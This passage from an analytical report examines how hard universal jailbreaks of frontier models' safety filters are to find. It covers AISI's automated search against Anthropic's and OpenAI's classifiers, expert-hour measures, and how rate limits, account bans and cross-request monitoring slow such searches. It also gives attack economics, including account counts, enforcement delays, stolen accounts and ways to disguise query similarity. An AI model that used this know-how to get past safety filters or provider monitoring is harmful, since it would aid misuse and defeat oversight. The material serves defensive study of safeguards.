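The score measures how many specific technical details the model gives in its answers to questions not used in the search. Without an attack, it was 0% on both systems. The averages leave out empty responses, so they overstate what an attacker would get from a typical query.

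The dollar cost is surprisingly low, but it covers only the queries. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the method took months to develop. A researcher at a leading AI company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. AISI has withheld some of the details, and both companies have developed countermeasures.

AISI also ran the search on accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary account would probably be banned after so many blocked requests, which is why AISI recommends monitoring traffic across many requests.

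The search targeted only the filters. AISI got past the models' own refusals with simple jailbreaks that people had found, which it describes as much easier to develop than an attack on the filter. So the filter provides most of the protection for these topics.

Random changes, the basis of Best-of-N, did not work here. In a separate test, AISI attacked a simple filter made by prompting GPT-4.1 nano. The new search got past it in 25,000 to 30,000 queries, while randomly chosen text never did. Anthropic's filter took more than 20 times as many queries.

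AISI probably attacked a version of Anthropic's filter that predates the final system described above. Anthropic began testing that system on real traffic on 1 December 2025, four days after the date AISI gives for its target. The 660,000 queries are therefore not a good measure of how well the newest design resists this kind of search. The successor's bounty isn't either, because its participants made only 198,000 attempts in total.

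### Filtered topics and everything else

The text-only attack ReCode averaged 7.2 calls per request on GPT-5, while the search against GPT-5's filter took 800,000 calls, mainly because the two attacks faced different defences. ReCode was tested on a general list of harmful requests, for which the main obstacle was usually the model's refusal training. The filter guards a narrow topic where OpenAI has added much stronger protection.

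OpenAI's filter has two stages. Cunningham and colleagues note that the first checks only whether the content is about biology, so a request for a phishing email wouldn't reach the second, which uses more compute.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that his team at AISI needed about five hours to jailbreak a model on biological misuse but only about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model on other kinds of harm. This difference also explains why a company can accurately report strong results for a new model on the same day that users post jailbreaks of it, since the company and the users are testing different topics.

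The two query counts also measure different things. ReCode's 7.2 calls are for one request, and the attacker has to start again for the next. AISI's 800,000 queries produced a jailbreak that works on many questions. If an attacker used it on 100 questions, that would be 8,000 queries per question, plus the calls needed to get the answers. This is still about a thousand times ReCode's figure, so reuse explains only part of the gap.

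The boundary between filtered and unfiltered topics isn't always clear. Anthropic's service blocked many of ReCode's calls, although the requests came from the same general list. A filter can react to a jailbreak's form as well as its subject, and a provider may run several filters.

Providers keep strong filters narrow because a broad one would block too many ordinary users. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because defenders often do the same things as attackers. According to a list Anthropic has published, the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 aim to block malware development and, for now, exploit development, which is also a normal part of professional security testing. They aren't meant to block debugging or fixing known flaws. They also don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, although separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics.

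Anthropic also blocks many lower-risk requests as a "safety margin", so a request has to look clearly safe to pass. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin makes the filter harder to get past but blocks more legitimate work.

The same model can also come with different filters for different customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the two have identical weights. Fable is available to everyone, while vetted users of Mythos face looser filters in areas such as biology. A success rate measured on one therefore doesn't apply to the other.

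### Hours of expert work

People still find many of the jailbreaks that beat filters, so testers often measure difficulty by the hours it takes to find one. AISI reports a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse between two models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. According to Davies, the first model took about ten minutes to break, using an attack that was already public, and the second took more than seven hours. He attributes the improvement mainly to deliberate investment in defences, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. AISI had still broken every system it had tested.

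In 2026, specialists still seem to need only hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Six hours is close to the figures for biology a year earlier, so this result shows no sign that the 40-fold increase has continued, although the topics and models differ.

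OpenAI tested the next model, GPT-5.6, more heavily. The company reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents), or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. But according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security vendor, AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours, and OpenAI fixed the specific attacks that AISI had reported.

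Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5 look much better. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that participants in a public bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. They did find two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks. In Anthropic's own automated tests on cybersecurity tasks, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back and try again after a block.

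The 1,000 hours and AISI's six hours aren't comparable. The bounty total combines the work of many people with different skills, while AISI's team has spent years breaking such systems and starts with its own tools. AISI has also sometimes had unusual access. In earlier tests of OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of its safety monitors and switched off some of its enforcement. An outsider with the same skills would probably need longer than AISI, but a bounty in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak doesn't show that a specialist team would fail.

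It can also be hard to tell whether a jailbreak has succeeded. According to Anthropic, when Fable 5's filter detects a cybersecurity request, the service switches to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of returning nothing. An attacker may therefore receive a useful-looking answer from Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one.

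Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which partly answers Willison's objection. The scale grades a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero on the last of these, but it can still rank as serious if it scores highly on the others. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical" severity, the highest grade, for Fable 5.1, which doesn't rule out less severe ones.

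## Rate limits and account closures: turning query counts into time, money and exposure

Davies and colleagues ran their 660,000-query search against Anthropic's filter on accounts exempt from bans. The provider limits how fast ordinary customers can send requests and how much they can spend, and it may close an account if too many of its requests look suspicious. Account closure is usually the biggest obstacle to a long search. All three measures do little to stop an attack that needs only a few calls.

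### Published limits

Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists caps on requests and tokens per minute and on monthly spending. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists similar per-minute limits for that model. Google publishes spending limits for the Gemini API, but customers have to check their accounts for their request limits. The table shows the standard paid tiers in late 2026, with request limits for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 (combined) and for GPT-6 Astra.

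| Provider and tier | How a customer qualifies | Requests per minute | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | Assigned automatically | 4,000 | $500 a month |
| Anthropic, Build | Assigned automatically | 10,000 | $1,000 a month |
| Anthropic, Scale | Assigned automatically | 13,000 | $200,000 a month |
| OpenAI, Build | $5 of credit | 5,000 | Set for each customer |
| OpenAI, Launch | $100 of credit | 10,000 | Set for each customer |
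| OpenAI, Grow | $500 of credit | 15,000 | Set for each customer |
| Google, Tier 1 | A billing account | Not public | $10 per ten minutes, $250 cap |
| Google, Tier 2 | $100 paid, plus 3 days | Not public | $50 per ten minutes, $2,000 cap |
| Google, Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, plus 30 days | Not public | $200 per ten minutes, cap of $20,000 or more |

The credit thresholds for OpenAI come from Respan, a software vendor. OpenAI confirms that customers move up automatically as they buy credit, but Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* says that no deposit or purchase raises a customer's tier. New Anthropic customers may also start in an "Evaluation" tier with lower, unpublished limits, which Anthropic describes as part of its protection against fraud and abuse. Someone who keeps opening new accounts would probably find it harder to build up a required account history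 than to make a small payment.

Rate limits can change quickly. In September 2026, the lowest paid tier for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra allowed 500 requests a minute. By October, OpenAI had reorganised its tiers, and the lowest one allowed 5,000.

### From calls to hours and dollars

A customer often reaches the token limit well before the request limit. Suppose each call to Claude Fable 5 has 500 tokens of input and 500 of output. The Start tier allows 4,000 requests a minute but only 100,000 output tokens, enough for 200 such calls. If a filter blocks every request before the model replies, the input limit of 500,000 tokens applies instead, and the customer can make 1,000 calls a minute.

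GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists the same prices for Claude Fable 5. At these prices, a full answer in this example costs 3 cents, and a blocked request costs half a cent if the provider charges for the input. The next table adds a rate of 50 calls a minute to show the effect of a much stricter limit.

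| Calls | Example | At 50 a minute | At 200 a minute | At 1,000 a minute | Cost, full answers | Cost, all blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ReNeLLM's average on older models | 5 seconds | 1 second | Under 1 second | $0.12 | $0.02 |
| 100 | Budget for PAIR, TAP and BoN in the eleven-attack comparison | 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 6 seconds | $3 | $0.50 |
| 10,000 | Longest Best-of-N run | 3.3 hours | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | $300 | $50 |
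| 660,000 | Search against Anthropic's filter | 9.2 days | 2.3 days | 11 hours | $19,800 | $3,300 |

The first three rows are for one harmful request each, while the 660,000 calls produced a jailbreak that works on many.

The times are minimums. PAIR and similar attacks use each reply to write the next prompt, so their speed also depends on how quickly the model replies. If a reply takes five seconds, 10,000 calls in sequence take about 14 hours, even without a rate limit. The costs for GPT-6 Astra are probably too low as well, because it always reasons before answering and OpenAI bills the reasoning as output.

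Rate limits do almost nothing against templates, transfer attacks or the better rewriting attacks. In the comparison by He and colleagues, one CodeAttack template succeeded on the first call for 62% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B. A provider that wanted to stretch even 100 calls over a day would have to allow only one every 14 minutes, which would make the service useless for most customers. Rate limits delay Best-of-N by a few hours at most. They substantially slow only searches that need hundreds of thousands of calls, and a patient attacker could still wait nine days for one to finish.

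Spending limits can be stricter. On Anthropic's Start tier, which allows $500 a month, the $3,300 for 660,000 blocked requests would have to be spread over seven months. On Google's lowest tier, a model with the same prices could give only 33 full answers a minute, and a run of 10,000 would reach the $250 cap before it finished. But these limits protect expensive models much better than cheap ones. The actual search cost one-twentieth of a cent per query on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its $330 bill would have fitted within one month's allowance on the Start tier.

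### How long an account lasts

Suppose a provider flags a share *f* of an attacker's queries and closes the account after *k* flags. On average, the account then lasts for

queries per account = k / f

If the provider flags half the queries and allows ten flags, an account lasts for 20 queries. A search of 660,000 queries would need about 33,000 accounts. Getting that many accounts is a much bigger obstacle than the 11 hours the search would take at 1,000 calls a minute.

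Shorter attacks lose much less. An attacker making four calls per request would collect two flags each time and could complete five requests before losing the account. ReCode, which averaged 14.3 calls per request on Claude Sonnet 4.6, falls in between. If each of its blocked calls (40.4%) counted as a flag, it would reach ten flags after about 25 calls, not quite enough for two requests.

The formula treats *f* as constant. If the prompts improve during the search, the filter should flag fewer of them, so the attacker could need fewer accounts than the formula gives. A finished jailbreak that gets past the filter may draw few flags when someone uses it, even if the search for it drew hundreds of thousands.

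The formula also assumes that the provider acts at once, but on GPT-5, OpenAI usually lets seven days pass between the first errors and the loss of access. At 1,000 calls a minute, an attacker could make 10 million calls in that time, enough to complete the 660,000-query search about 15 times, unless the errors or another measure interrupted it. A provider that closes accounts after ten flags but takes a week to do so has a much weaker defence than one that allows 100 flags and acts within a minute.

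OpenAI can also act more quickly by delaying a reply while it runs further checks, and in a high-confidence case it blocks the individual user's identifier completely. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporarily revoking access to its specialised cybersecurity models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. In June 2026, OpenAI warned that an account sending many risky requests in a short time could face extra checks on every request to two GPT-5.6 models, even on unrelated subjects. The July version of OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* omits that warning, so it is unclear whether the practice continued.

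Anthropic and Google also respond to repeated violations. Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on account-wide thresholds and may ban accounts that repeatedly break its rules. Google's *Additional usage policies* lists an email, temporary limits, suspension and, for serious violations, permanent closure, which can extend to other Google services. None of these documents gives a value for *k*, and attackers could use a published value to work out how many flags they can draw before the company acts.

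### Flags on honest customers

If flags fell on customers at random, a low limit on flags would do little harm. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a customer who makes 1,000 requests would get 0.5 flags on average, and the chance of getting ten or more would be about one in six billion.

In practice, flags cluster on people whose work resembles misuse. Suppose one customer in 100 is a biologist, and the biologists receive all the flags. The average flag rate is still 0.05%, but the rate for biologists is 5%. With a limit of ten flags, a typical biologist would lose the account after about 200 requests. Among a million customers, the rule would eventually close the accounts of nearly all 10,000 biologists and no others.

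A provider therefore can't treat every alarm as evidence against the customer. Forrester repeats Anthropic's figure that Claude Fable 5 sends fewer than 5% of sessions to a weaker model because of a possible risk. If the rate were near 5% and each of those sessions counted as a flag, honest customers would soon reach ten flags. The provider needs a second, stricter judgment about which flags suggest an attack, and probably a person to review borderline cases.

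It can also place fewer restrictions on known professionals. OpenAI's Trusted Access programmes do this for security professionals and for biologists at approved organisations. But in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone who works in a lab complains of being limited in half of that work, with no way to apply as an individual. One complaint is little evidence of how common the problem is, but this is the group in which the arithmetic predicts it.

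Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the same period, it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals. These figures cover every reason for a ban, including use from an unsupported country, so they don't show how many jailbreakers Anthropic caught. The 11% figure isn't an error rate for all bans either, since most banned users never appealed.

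### Patterns across many requests

A provider that only counts flags misses most of the evidence a long search leaves. A program that changes a few tokens at a time sends thousands of nearly identical prompts, and the provider could notice this even if each prompt looked harmless. Davies and colleagues recommend batch-level monitoring, which checks for such patterns across many requests or accounts.

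The idea of comparing successive queries came from work on image classifiers, where an attacker submits slightly altered copies of a picture until the classifier mislabels one. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing earlier queries and looking for new ones that are unusually similar. They called the defence stateful because it keeps this record. They also introduced attacks that disguise the similarity.

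In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) later improved on this by working out how a defence judged similarity and then adapting their queries to it. On several image datasets, this raised the attacks' success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%. Detection rates measured only on attackers who ignore the defence are therefore too optimistic, as they are for filters.

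Text needs a different measure of similarity. A common method splits each prompt into shingles, which are short overlapping runs of words. A 100-word prompt has 98 three-word shingles. Changing one word in the middle alters three of them, so the old and new versions share 95 of their 101 distinct shingles, or 94%. Two unrelated prompts usually share almost none.

Google appears to use something like this on at least one model. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says Google may create "anonymized shingles" from customers' traffic and analyse usage patterns, but the document covers only the "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon. Google doesn't explain how it compares the shingles or how often the method detects misuse.

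Flagging accounts only because their queries are similar would cause many false alarms, since ordinary software also sends similar queries. A company that sorts support messages, for example, may send the same page of instructions with each one. Even a seemingly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose 100 accounts in a million are searching for a jailbreak, and the detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000. It would flag 95 attackers and about 1,000 honest customers, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts would be attackers.

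If the provider also required several flags from a safeguard classifier, it might reduce false alarms to one honest account in 100,000. About 90% of the alarms would then be correct, provided the detector still caught 95% of the attackers. These rates are invented, and the three companies' documentation gives no real ones, but the example shows that a detector for millions of accounts needs a false-alarm rate far below 0.1% unless people check its results.

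If a provider recognises the same search in many accounts, it can count the flags from all of them together towards closure. In the extreme case, the search that needed 33,000 accounts would end after 20 queries, however many accounts the attacker had. Rewriting attacks are harder to link because their prompts share less wording, and an attack that takes four calls leaves hardly any pattern to find.

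### Changing the defence during the search

A provider that detects an attack can also use it to improve the filter. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* by taking one example of each jailbreak strategy, using a language model to generate many similar ones, and training a filter on the results. The best version reduced the success rate more than 240-fold for attacks like the examples and more than 15-fold for less similar variants.

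The method depends on the provider noticing the first example and may not help against a new strategy, but it gives rate limits a second use. A search that takes 11 hours may finish before anyone responds, while one that takes nine days gives the provider time to retrain the filter. A prompt that the attacker optimised against the old version may then fail.

### What the provider doesn't see

The calculation of 33,000 accounts assumes each new account is hard to get. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lets a person verify only one account or organisation with a physical government ID, but OpenAI asks for this only for some products and models. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks for "a few use cases", with a photo ID and sometimes a selfie. The distillation campaigns Anthropic has described involved thousands of fake accounts, so well-organised groups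 can evidently get many. Accounts stolen from real customers are harder to detect because they come with a history of normal use.

Monitoring over time also requires stored data, which some customers don't want a provider to keep. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days for keeping prompts and replies on its Fable and Mythos models, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. After companies in regulated industries objected, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring that sends its warnings to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to review them.

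This should work well for a bank whose employee has lost a password. It is less useful if the customer is the attacker, although eligible companies are unlikely to be attackers. Until the system is ready, some customers can use the Fable models with no data retention. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to these customers.

OpenAI is trying to avoid the same trade-off. It offers zero data retention for GPT-6 Astra to eligible API customers, subject to approval. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a system in August for monitoring safety without keeping prompts or replies. On its specialised cybersecurity models, OpenAI applies thresholds to all customers and also blocks individual suspicious requests from those with zero retention.

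Monitoring can also have gaps when customers buy a model through another company. Google Cloud resells Claude and GPT models and logs all prompts to the most capable ones, along with their replies, for up to 30 days, with exemptions for approved projects. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the customer must let Google share this data with Anthropic. But Google also logs suspicious prompts to its own ordinary models, and customers with a negotiated Google Cloud contract are exempt from this by default. An application built on OpenAI's API may also omit user identifiers, which OpenAI recommends but doesn't require. Without them, OpenAI must either tolerate flagged requests or restrict everyone who uses the application.

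When an attacker runs the search on an open-weight model, the provider of the closed model sees only the finished prompt, perhaps once.
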